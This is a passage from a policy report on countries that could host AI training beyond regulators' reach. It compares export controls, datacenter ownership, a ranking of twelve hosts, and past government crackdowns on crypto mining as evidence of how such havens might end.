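| Malaysia | 1 (1) | Two large sites tracked by Epoch AI | Yes | Yes, except for American companies | None known |
| Indonesia | 5 (2) | No comparable figure | Yes | Yes, except for American companies | None known |
| Thailand | 3 (2) | No comparable figure | Yes | Yes, except for American companies | None known |
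| India | 9 (3) | 5 GW announced | Yes | No | Voluntary guidelines, 2025 |
| Brazil | 5 (1) | 2.5 GW announced | Yes | Yes, except for American companies | Bill passed by the Senate, 2024 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | A state supercomputer, 2025 | Landlocked | Yes, approval presumed | In force since January 2026 |
| Paraguay | 0 | No comparable figure | Landlocked | No | None known |
| Ethiopia | 0 | No comparable figure | Landlocked | Unclear | None known |
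| Norway | 1 (0) | 230 MW announced at Narvik, 2025 | Yes | No | Adopting the EU AI Act |
| Iceland | 0 | 1 supercomputer | A few | No | Adopting the EU AI Act |

A country licence is permission an exporter needs because of where the chips are going. Even for countries marked "no" in the table, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the datacenter will give Chinese and certain other customers more than 12 million TPP.

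Reliable figures for operating AI capacity are missing for all twelve countries. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give a figure. Announcements are a poor substitute for these figures. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks about two million of Nvidia's recent Grace-Blackwell chips worldwide and finds that buyers have installed just under 5% of them, while about 80% have only been announced.

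The table also omits power prices, because large datacenters negotiate their own contracts and published tariffs are a poor guide to what they pay. The cable column shows only whether a country has a coast where cables could land. The AI law column is provisional, since several of these governments were drafting laws in 2025 and 2026. No law in the table is known to require anyone to report a training run based on where the chips are located.

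### The Gulf: plenty of power, and chips on conditions

AI companies began looking to the Gulf because they were short of electricity at home. When Transformer examined the deals in late 2024, Tim Fist, co-author of a report on the power shortage, said that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had a record of building power plants fast. They also had lighter permitting and governments eager to invest. Alexander (2026) reaches a similar view in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. He finished a broadly optimistic assessment in late February 2026 and, as his title indicates, still favoured the region after war broke out there.

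American officials worried about China. Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that models trained in the Gulf would be much easier for China to steal, and that a Gulf host could rent its chips to Chinese users or train models for them. He added that a government has less influence over whether chips are used responsibly when they are abroad, which is the concern most relevant to compute havens.

The United States decided to supply the chips with conditions. In May 2025 it signed an AI agreement with the Emirates, which promised to match their own projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

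On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, a list made up mostly of American allies. The change made many military and industrial goods easier to export, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only certain recipients:

| Recipient in the Emirates | Does the exporter need a licence? |
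|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and everyone else | Yes, unless BIS approves them by name |

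The November 2026 rule kept licensing, with a presumption that BIS will approve applications for the Emirates. The National Law Review corrects press reports, which often described the change as an end to licensing. The rule also abolished an older, general scheme for approving foreign datacenters (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so the list of approved names now matters more.

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. Approval does not lift the separate controls on how recipients use the chips. Those controls include BIS's November restriction on datacenters with Chinese customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). G42 therefore can't simply import chips under its exemption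 and rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

The published terms cover who gets the chips, but do not require anyone to report a training run or test a model for dangerous abilities. The omission makes little difference for the eight American companies, because California's SB 53 covers a large developer's training wherever it happens. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. If they become American, the United States will be able to regulate them directly more easily.

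The largest gap concerns the Emirati government. Its agencies can import advanced chips without a licence, and no known Emirati law would require them to disclose to outsiders a model they trained for their own use. They could also provide one site of a split run for a partner abroad, as long as the partner's ownership did not trigger the controls on China. Nothing suggests they have done this, but an American regulator would have few ways to find out.

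Saudi Arabia has had no equivalent of the July rule. Its buyers still need a licence under BIS's current list, although BIS now presumes approval. Air Street Press puts Humain's programme at up to about 600,000 GPUs, including those announced and those being installed. That is about 17 times the number approved in November 2025, so most of Humain's plan depends on further American decisions.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

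A data embassy is a set of computers in one country that a second country's law protects or governs. Estonia feared losing its public records in a cyberattack or an invasion, so in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep backups in a datacenter there, with protection similar to an embassy's.

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would take the idea much further by allowing three arrangements. In a *private hub*, a foreign government would run its own datacenter in the kingdom for its own use, as Estonia does in Luxembourg. In an *extended hub*, a company would run the datacenter and serve customers under a foreign country's law, with both governments' agreement. In a *virtual hub*, a Saudi provider would host a customer's data under the law of a foreign country approved by the Saudi authorities. That country's courts could give orders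 about the data.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has adopted the law since. The proposal seems aimed at foreign customers who do not want Saudi officials to have access to their data.

The effect on AI oversight would depend on the guest country's law. If France had an extended hub near Riyadh, French courts might have more power over the machines there than over those in an ordinary Saudi datacenter. If the guest country had no AI law, possibly neither government would ask about training, and Saudi inspectors might have no right to enter. However, the draft mainly concerns data, and a rule that covers the developer or the chips would still apply.

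### Cheap power, few chips

Paraguay, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan have all attracted crypto mining, which also uses a lot of electricity. Paraguay shares the huge Itaipú dam with Brazil and has long produced more electricity than it uses. Ethiopia opened the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in September 2025, with a capacity of more than 5,000 megawatts. The Californian developer's 22,000-chip site would need 29 megawatts, well under 1% of the dam's capacity. Kazakhstan has cheap coal power but has struggled with power shortages.

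All three are landlocked, so their international traffic has to cross a neighbour to reach most undersea cables. This would hurt a cloud business with customers abroad but is a smaller obstacle for a split run. Google's researchers trained across four regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and an overland cable can carry far more than that. A neighbour could still interrupt the connection.

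The three countries lack chips and suitable buildings. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no cloud region in any of them. Kazakhstan opened a state supercomputer with Nvidia's H200 chips in 2025, but one national machine would have little capacity to spare for a large foreign customer.

An exporter needs a country licence to send H100s to a Malaysian company but not to a Paraguayan one. This is probably because so few chips have gone to Paraguay that BIS has had no reason to worry about them. A&O Shearman notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the licensing list, so an order for 22,000 chips could quickly put Paraguay on it.

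Ethiopia's position is less certain. BIS does not place it in any of the restricted groups, but says that the State Department's list of arms embargoes overrides its own table. The State Department restricted arms exports to Ethiopia in 2021. If that restriction still counts as an embargo, BIS would refuse chip licences for Ethiopia by default.

A country can also have an AI law without overseeing training. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI and requires labels on some AI-generated content, but does not appear to set a compute threshold.

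### Norway and Iceland

Norway and Iceland have renewable power, cool weather and courts that investors trust, and exporters can send them advanced chips without a country licence. In July 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 230-megawatt site at Narvik in northern Norway, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs planned by the end of 2026. Iceland is smaller and depends on a few sea cables, but those cables would be enough for most low-communication training.

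Both countries belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of EU law to a few non-members, and both have been preparing to adopt the EU AI Act. But the Act would not require the local company to report a training run half done at Narvik if the company never offered the model in Europe.

Norway at least has more information about its datacenters than the other countries do. Since 2025, its law has required datacenter operators to register with the communications authority and give details of their owners, managers and services. The register does not record training runs, but an official who heard about a suspicious one could use it to find out whom to contact. A register like this is cheap, and any of the other countries could copy it without first settling its policy on AI safety.

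### Who owns the datacenters

Knowing whom to contact is harder in much of the world. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 existing and planned datacenter projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. It used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity because most projects had no published chip count.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
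|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | close to 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies account for three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. Their share of all the investment could be between 48% and 84%, depending on who runs the unidentified projects. The Chinese figures are probably too low, since China publishes little about its computing. The dataset also combines AI datacenters with ordinary ones and finished projects with planned ones, so it shows only roughly who has a presence in each country.

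More recent evidence also suggests that American companies are heavily involved. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index released in April 2026, tracks more than 170 national projects meant to give countries AI of their own. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner, so roughly half of the projects have American help. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment.

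The chips are also mostly American designs, but they were spread very unevenly when Lehdonvirta and colleagues did their census. The researchers divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI chips. Of the twelve countries here, only India offered the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil had only the V100, which dates from 2017, and the other six had no AI chips to rent.

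The census is three years old, and it missed private datacenters and Google's own processors. The United Arab Emirates had no cloud AI chips in 2023 and now has some of the world's largest plans for them. But the overall concentration had not changed much by May 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth. That estimate came from a sample that Epoch AI believed covered only 10% to 20% of the total.

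### Why a foreign owner brings foreign law

International law gives a state two common grounds for applying its rules to a datacenter. Under the *territorial principle*, it can regulate what happens in its territory. Under the *nationality principle*, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

Suppose the local company rents chips in Jakarta from an American cloud provider. Indonesia can regulate the building, but the United States can also regulate the provider. If an American court ordered the provider to produce records of the customer's computing, the provider could not refuse just because the machines were in Jakarta. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

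The review of 775 projects calls such an operator a "jurisdictional hook" but cautions that a legal claim is not the same as control. Indonesia might forbid the provider from releasing the records, or the provider might run the site through an Indonesian subsidiary and argue that the order doesn't reach it. The result depends on how much pressure each government can apply, and an American cloud company has much more to lose in the United States than in any one foreign market.

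A foreign owner can therefore make a country with no AI law a worse place to hide a training site. The review found American but no Chinese operators in 26 countries, Chinese but no American operators in eight, and both in Norway and Saudi Arabia. An American safety regulator could seek records from American operators through its own courts, but would need Beijing's help to get them from Chinese operators. It would need the host government's help if a local company ran the site, and if the operator were unknown, it would not know which government to ask.

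### The case for light rules

Governments that want datacenters have reasons to avoid AI rules other than attracting secretive developers. Gulf governments want industries that will outlast oil. India and many other countries want domestic computing capacity so that their public services depend less on foreign companies. These governments see a law written for a few AI labs in California as a burden on an industry they have barely begun to build.

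Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, has argued against overregulating AI by comparing it to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on the printing press, which he blames for holding back the Middle East. India's guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures because the government saw no immediate need for a separate AI act. A host could also defend light oversight by pointing out that the United States, which has far more AI chips than any other country, revoked its own federal reporting order.

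These are good arguments against copying a long, complicated foreign law, but they are less convincing against a simple duty to report very large training runs. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect almost nobody in these countries today, so it would cost local companies almost nothing. It is also unlikely to drive away much investment. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models the returns on datacenters in different countries, found that the wait for power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A country can offer fast power connections and still ask the largest customers what they are training.

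A country's fear of acting alone is more reasonable. If Malaysia required reports and Thailand did not, a developer with a choice might prefer Thailand, even if reporting were only a small burden. This is a reason for neighbours to adopt the same rule together.

### Ranking the twelve

The ranking below scores twelve countries on power, datacenter space, chips and fibre. It omits the other two inputs to the previous section's scoring method, skilled staff and predictable law, because comparable evidence on them is too thin to score all twelve. Each country gets 2 for weak, 5 for middling or 8 for strong on each input. These scores are rough judgements, particularly for power.

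The chip score applies to a company like the local company, which is neither American nor owned by an entity in an arms-embargoed country. A country gets 8 if it has a substantial supply of advanced chips and exporters need no country licence. It gets 5 if it meets only one of those conditions, and 2 if it meets neither or its status is unclear. Landlocked countries get 2 for fibre.

The standard weights keep the earlier proportions of about 31% each for power and chips and about 19% each for space and fibre. One alternative gives power half the weight and the other gives chips half, with the rest split equally among the remaining three inputs.

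| Country | Power | Space | Chips | Fibre | Standard weights | Power counts for half | Chips count for half | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| India | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Brazil | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5 |
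| Malaysia | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Iceland | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Thailand | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Paraguay | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Ethiopia | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If power counts for half of the score, the Emirates ties with Norway, Saudi Arabia and Brazil overtake India, and Paraguay ties with Iceland, Indonesia and Thailand. If chips count for half, India ties with Norway for first place and Iceland ties with the Emirates. A one-step error in a power or chip score changes the standard result by about 0.9, so the order among the top nine is not reliable. The gap between those nine and the bottom three is more reliable because it also appears when countries are ranked by their weakest input.

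The ranking changes for an American developer. American companies need no country licence in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, so those countries' chip scores rise to 8. With the standard weights, Brazil then ties with Norway at 7.4 and Malaysia rises to 7.1. The Emirates would reach 8.0 for one of the eight companies on BIS's list, but would stay at 7.1 for an American company outside it, such as Anthropic.

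A high score means a country could host a site, so Norway's top ranking is not a criticism. The countries that matter most to a regulator have a high score, little oversight of training, and operators that foreign governments can't easily reach.

India is a stronger candidate than its reputation might suggest. It has datacenters, chips and cables, its AI guidelines are voluntary, and exporters need no country licence to supply it. The review of 775 projects found that countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. There is no evidence that a developer has gone to India to avoid oversight, but a reporting agreement that included India would cover a large amount of computing that American chip licences do not.

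The Emirates comes next, mainly because of its government agencies and the local companies on the approved list. In Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Southeast Asia, the United States already reviews chip exports to local buyers, so it could ask about training as a condition of a licence. Paraguay, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan need less attention for now. A large chip order or a new datacenter with a high-capacity power connection would show that this had changed, and either would probably be visible months before a training run could begin.

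## How host countries shut down crypto mining

Paraguay, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan came last in the ranking of possible hosts, but all three have hosted crypto miners. Bitcoin miners run machines that race to guess the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Miners need the machines, cheap power and a modest internet connection. They have no local customers, so they can go wherever electricity is cheapest and the government doesn't object. Several governments have welcomed miners and later cut them off, and these cases are the best available evidence of how a compute haven might end.

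### China's ban

China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the government acted, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Many Chinese miners were also used to moving, because each year they took their machines from Xinjiang, which has coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower is cheap there. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season.

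China, then the largest host country, cracked down on crypto mining in May and June 2021. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network fell by 38% in June, which *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes was roughly China's share. The network had almost fully recovered by 21 December, about six months after the ban, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

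The Cambridge centre, where Rauchs worked, published these shares of world mining:

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | not given | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | not given | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The country figures are less reliable than the network total. They come from four mining pools (groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards), which covered about 37% of the network in the first data release. The pools report where miners appear to connect from, which miners can fake with a virtual private network. By this measure, Ireland and Germany each had more than 4% of world mining in August 2021, although Rauchs found little or no evidence of real mining in either country.

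In the table, China's reported share of world mining jumps from zero in August to 22% in September. Nobody could build that many hidden sites in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it likely that many miners had carried on covertly and disguised their location until they felt safer. But the network's total computing power, which doesn't depend on where miners claim to be, fell by 38%. Most Chinese miners must therefore have stopped in June, and some must have restarted soon afterwards, using off-grid power and small, scattered sites.

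Covert mining in China seems to have lasted. Bitcoin News reports an estimate by the mining company Luxor that China still had 14% of world mining four years after the ban, behind only the United States and Russia. Luxor's method differs from Cambridge's and, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, combines pool data with machine sales and the software that miners install. Luxor put the American share at 37.5% in early 2026 (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*). A Cambridge survey of mining companies in 2025 put the American share of reported mining at 75.4%, according to Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*. Because the estimates differ so much, it is safer to follow one series over time than to compare the two.

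### Kazakhstan: from open arms to disconnection

Kazakhstan, which has cheap coal power and borders China, legalised mining in 2020 and welcomed the miners China had expelled "with open arms", according to Fortune (2021). Electricity demand had been growing by 1% or 2% a year but grew by 8% in 2021, according to Estecahandy's *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. The energy minister later gave a lower figure of 6.1%, still about three times the usual rate (KOREM, *Kazakhstan's Energy Minister Discusses Crypto-Mining and Its Impact on the Power System*).

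The Rainforest Journalism Fund estimates that mining used more than 7% of the country's generating capacity by the end of 2021, enough to turn a surplus into a deficit. The government didn't know where much of this load was. An energy official told The Diplomat (2021) that 50 mining companies had registered and "the rest work in the shadows".

Kazakhstan's energy ministry considered limiting new miners' consumption but dropped the idea after a public discussion in October 2021. It instead had the law amended so that the grid operator, KEGOC, could cut miners off during a shortage. Xive, a company that housed other people's mining machines, received an official inquiry about its operations in September, and the site's owner filled in the paperwork. Xive then lost power about half the time, then 80% of the time, and after a few weeks all the time (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Xive was easier to disconnect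 because it was one of the companies that had answered the government's questions.

In January 2022 mass protests in Kazakhstan, partly over fuel prices and power shortages, turned violent and more than 230 people died. Internet access went down, and the major mining pools lost about 14% of their computing power in less than two days, according to BusinessLIVE's *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining* (2022). KEGOC then cut off power to mining companies from 24 to 31 January, Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* reports. The cutoff came too late to prevent a blackout on 25 January, which left southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan without power for about twelve hours.

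In Kazakhstan, officials and police stopped 34 illegal mining sites with a combined load of 202 megawatts over three days in February, according to the Prime Minister's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* says the authorities disconnected even mines run by relatives of powerful people.

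Miners reacted in different ways. BitFuFu, one of the largest, abandoned its machines in Kazakhstan and concentrated on the United States, while the Chinese company Canaan was adding 10,000 machines, according to The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. Vincent Liu, who had moved his operation from China, told Reuters in an article carried by Business Recorder that he would probably keep part of it in Kazakhstan and move some elsewhere.

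Kazakhstan's falling share of world mining overstates how many machines left at first. Cambridge's figures imply that Kazakh mining rose from about 22 exahashes a second in August 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) to 27.3 in October, then slipped to 24.8 in January 2022. The country's share fell by more than a quarter between August and January because mining grew faster elsewhere, especially in the United States.

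Taxes and licences did more to shrink the legal industry. The number of registered miners fell from 195 in 2022 to 55 in 2024, according to Daniyar Mubarakov, the head of the miners' association, in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Is Shifting from Restricting Cryptocurrency Mining to Its Development*. Miners could buy surplus grid power only by auction, mostly at night. They paid an extra 2 tenge (less than half a US cent) per kilowatt-hour of grid power and had to sell 75% of their bitcoins through exchanges in Astana. Mubarakov was lobbying for looser rules, but the fall is large enough to be convincing.

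The government has since invited large miners back. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026) describes a scheme, in force since July 2026, that reserves 300 megawatts from one coal plant for miners with at least 150 megawatts at a single address. These miners give the state a tenth of the coins they mine. The first project, of 90 megawatts, opened on 12 September, according to Profit.kz's *Газ и уголь будут использовать для майнинга в РК*. Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* reports that the number of registered companies has recovered to 78, but that their output fell to 2,300 bitcoins in 2025. A vice-minister quoted by Profit.kz puts that output at 3,600, so it is unclear whether legal mining is growing.

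In roughly three years, Kazakhstan's government also went from not knowing who its miners were to receiving regular reports on them. Its register now lists about 470,000 machines, and the mining pools report what they produce. The government built this system to collect tax and protect the grid, but a register of AI chips would need much the same things, including a list of owners and a legal duty to report.

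### Iran: licensed miners stop, hidden ones carry on

Iran legalised industrial mining in 2019. Electricity there is heavily subsidised, and sanctions make it hard to receive foreign payments, so turning power into bitcoins appealed to both miners and the state. By May 2021 cities were having blackouts, and the government ordered even licensed miners to stop for four months. It ordered another halt that winter.

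Cambridge's figures show that Iran's reported mining fell by 94% between August 2021 and January 2022. Licensed sites had known addresses, so the government could easily close them. It has never got unlicensed mining under control. ILNA's news report *برق مشترکان بدهکارِ استفادهکننده از برق غیرمجاز قطع میشود* says that the authorities have seized 291,108 illegal machines at 16,118 sites since 2020, with a combined load of 1,018 megawatts. Kayhan's *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر* cites an official estimate that illegal mining draws more than 2,000 megawatts. If that is right, the seized machines drew about half as much power as illegal mining does.

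Other estimates are lower. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Santraller vurulunca İran 50 milyar TL kar eden gizli para makinesinin tuşuna* reports about 700,000 machines drawing 1,000 megawatts. But ILNA's report puts a typical machine's draw at 3.5 kilowatts, and at that rate 700,000 machines would draw nearly 2,500 megawatts. The grid company also has a motive to blame miners for blackouts that old power stations and subsidised prices help to cause.

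Hidden miners escape detection because they are small. The seized machines averaged 18 per site, drawing about 63 kilowatts, and many were in homes, workshops and farms. Tips from the public led to 39% of the finds, field inspections to 15% and electricity workers to 13%. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that the authorities offer rewards for tips and that the deputy energy minister was still complaining about the problem in June 2026. On 2 December, ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026) reported that Iran's parliament had amended the law to make mining without a permit illegal, seven years after it first allowed licensed mining.

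### Hosts that chose milder or narrower limits

Russia bans crypto mining in some regions but still allows it in those with spare power. It legalised registered mining in 2024, then banned it in ten regions from 1 January 2025 until March 2031 because of its power use (Engadget, *Russia bans crypto mining in multiple regions, citing energy concerns*). In early 2026 Russia was still the world's second-largest mining country, with a 16.4% share by Luxor's estimate. In July 2026 the government announced a ban in Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk from 15 August until the end of 2032 (Abay, 2026, *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in Moscow, Kursk*). BTC-ECHO's *Russland verbietet Bitcoin Mining bis 2032* puts mining on Moscow's grid at about a gigawatt.

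Paraguay has so much hydropower that it had less need to disconnect miners. Its main complaint was electricity theft, since the state utility, ANDE, had found dozens of mines with illegal connections. In April 2024 senators proposed a 180-day ban but did not pass it. That summer ANDE raised the tariff for miners, and Congress lengthened the maximum prison sentence for stealing electricity to ten years. Large legal miners could tolerate these changes, and the Canadian company HIVE expanded in Paraguay in 2025.

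Ethiopia attracted mostly Chinese miners with cheap hydropower and welcomed the foreign currency they paid. About half its people have no electricity at home, which makes selling power to miners politically awkward. In 2025 the state power company stopped taking on new miners because it had no capacity left for them, but it kept existing contracts.

Norway announced in June 2025 that it planned a temporary ban on new datacenters for the kinds of crypto mining that use the most power. Closing a mine can raise other customers' electricity bills, however. In Hadsel, in northern Norway, residents had complained for years about the noise from a mine. When it closed in 2024, the local grid company lost its largest customer and raised everyone else's bills by about a fifth.

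Kuwait had already banned mining when it ran short of power in the spring of 2025. Officials raided houses in the Al-Wafrah area, some of which were using up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity, and the area's consumption fell by more than half within a week. Malaysia has been raiding miners for longer. Its police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, mostly over stolen electricity, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026).

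### How long a welcome lasts

The cases tend to follow the same sequence. Cheap power attracts miners, supply to households gets worse, people complain, and the government raises electricity tariffs, disconnects the miners or bans them.

| Host | Opening | First serious limit | Time between | What happened to the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Legal in 2020; influx from mid-2021 | Power cuts to miners, autumn 2021 | Months after the influx | Some left; registered miners fell 72% from 2022 to 2024; large ones returned in 2026 |
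| Iran | Legal in 2019 | Four-month halt, May 2021 | Under two years | Reported mining fell 94%; a large hidden load remains |
| Russia | Legal in 2024 | Ten regional bans, January 2025 | Months | Still second in the world |
| Paraguay | Influx from about 2021 | Higher tariffs, 2024 | About three years | Large legal miners mostly stayed |
| Ethiopia | Influx from about 2022 | No new miners, 2025 | About three years | Existing miners stayed |

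Spare power seems to explain much of the difference in how severely countries restricted mining. Kazakhstan and Iran ran short of electricity and cut miners off, while Paraguay and Ethiopia had surplus hydropower and could set milder limits. Five cases are too few to prove this, and Russia banned mining in some regions while others had plenty of power.

These governments acted because they wanted the electricity back, or payment for it. None said its main reason was what the machines were computing for foreigners. A host short of electricity might therefore close a compute haven without pressure from abroad, but a host with a lasting surplus, such as one of the Gulf states, might never have that reason to close one.

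### How far AI training would follow the same path

Higher electricity tariffs would be much less effective against AI than against crypto mining. Mubarakov puts electricity at 80% of the cost of producing a bitcoin, whereas the earlier estimate for a large AI site was 7% of annual costs. If a host doubled the price of power, mining a bitcoin would cost 80% more and running the AI site only 7% more. A government that wanted AI developers to leave would have to disconnect their sites or ban the work.

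AI equipment is also far more expensive to abandon. Mubarakov says a mining machine costs up to about 1.5 million tenge, or around $3,000, though some cost more. For a 3.5-kilowatt machine, that is less than $900 per kilowatt. Computing hardware for an AI site costs about $30,000 per kilowatt on Epoch AI's figures, roughly 35 times as much. BitFuFu could abandon its machines, but a developer with $3 billion of chips in a 100-megawatt hall would fight to stay. It would probably bring lawyers, lenders and perhaps its own government into the dispute, and the host country would know this before it acted.

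Mining machines are also easier to move than AI chips. Miners can pack them in shipping containers, plug them in wherever there is power, and switch them off for an hour, losing only that hour's income. The Bitcoin network recovered from China's ban within six months partly because so many countries could take the machines. A displaced AI cluster would have fewer places to go, because AI chips need fast internal networks and better cooling, and moving them may require a US license.

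An AI developer would also struggle to hide its training across small sites. A hidden site drawing 63 kilowatts, the average in Iran, could run about 48 H100s, so the Californian developer would need about 460 of them to replace its 22,000-chip hall. Low-communication training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Members of the public might also report the sites, since tips from neighbours and others led to 39% of Iran's finds. A government that decides to stop large-scale training on its territory should find it much easier than stopping Bitcoin mining.

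A host government may have no reason to shut down a training site in time. A 29-megawatt site is a seventh of the load that Kazakhstan stopped in three days of raids, and is unlikely to cause a national power shortage by itself. Miners there had several months between the influx and the general disconnection, whereas the training runs in the earlier examples last 100 days. A developer that rented an existing hall could finish before anyone objected, though one that had to build its own would be exposed for longer.

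A split run can survive the loss of one site, but not if all its hosts shut down their sites at the same time. In the winter of 2021–22, Kazakhstan and Iran cut off power to miners, and Kosovo banned mining during an energy crisis. Cold weather and high fuel prices affected all three countries at once. A developer that had chosen several hosts for their cheap, loosely regulated power could have lost most of its sites within a few weeks.

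### Protests against AI datacenters

Some governments prefer AI datacenters to crypto mines. Kazakhstan plans to let investors who pay for new generating capacity sell 70% of the extra power directly to miners or other large users, including AI datacenters. American miners such as CleanSpark and MARA are converting their grid connections for AI, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*. A crackdown on mining can therefore leave a country with spare grid connections to offer AI companies, although most mining halls would need rebuilding first.

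Residents often object to AI datacenters for the same reasons they objected to crypto mines, and also over water. In 2025 the Anacé, an indigenous people in Brazil's dry north-east, protested against a datacenter planned for TikTok in the city of Caucaia. They said that it threatened their water and that nobody had consulted them. People living near datacenters in Querétaro, in central Mexico, complained the same year of power cuts and water shortages, though it is hard to establish how much the datacenters contributed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large datacenter project after residents campaigned against it.

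Ireland has gone furthest through the sequence with datacenters, which use more than a fifth of its electricity. From 2021 the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed connections again for new datacenters that provide enough of their own generation or storage to match their demand. Like Kazakhstan, Ireland restricted an industry that had outgrown the grid and later readmitted the companies that could supply or pay for their own power.

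In these cases, opposition delayed or blocked new buildings but did not disconnect working ones. The protesters asked about water and electricity, and a developer could satisfy them completely without telling anyone what it was training.

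## Malaysia's datacenter boom and its response to United States pressure

Governments closed crypto mines because they wanted the electricity for other uses, but in Malaysia the pressure on datacenters came from abroad. By November 2026 the country had a large datacenter industry, almost no rules requiring operators to say who used their datacenters, and a dispute with the United States over where Nvidia's chips were going. The Malaysian government's response is the best available evidence of whether a lightly regulated host resists pressure from the country that supplies its chips.

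### Why Johor grew

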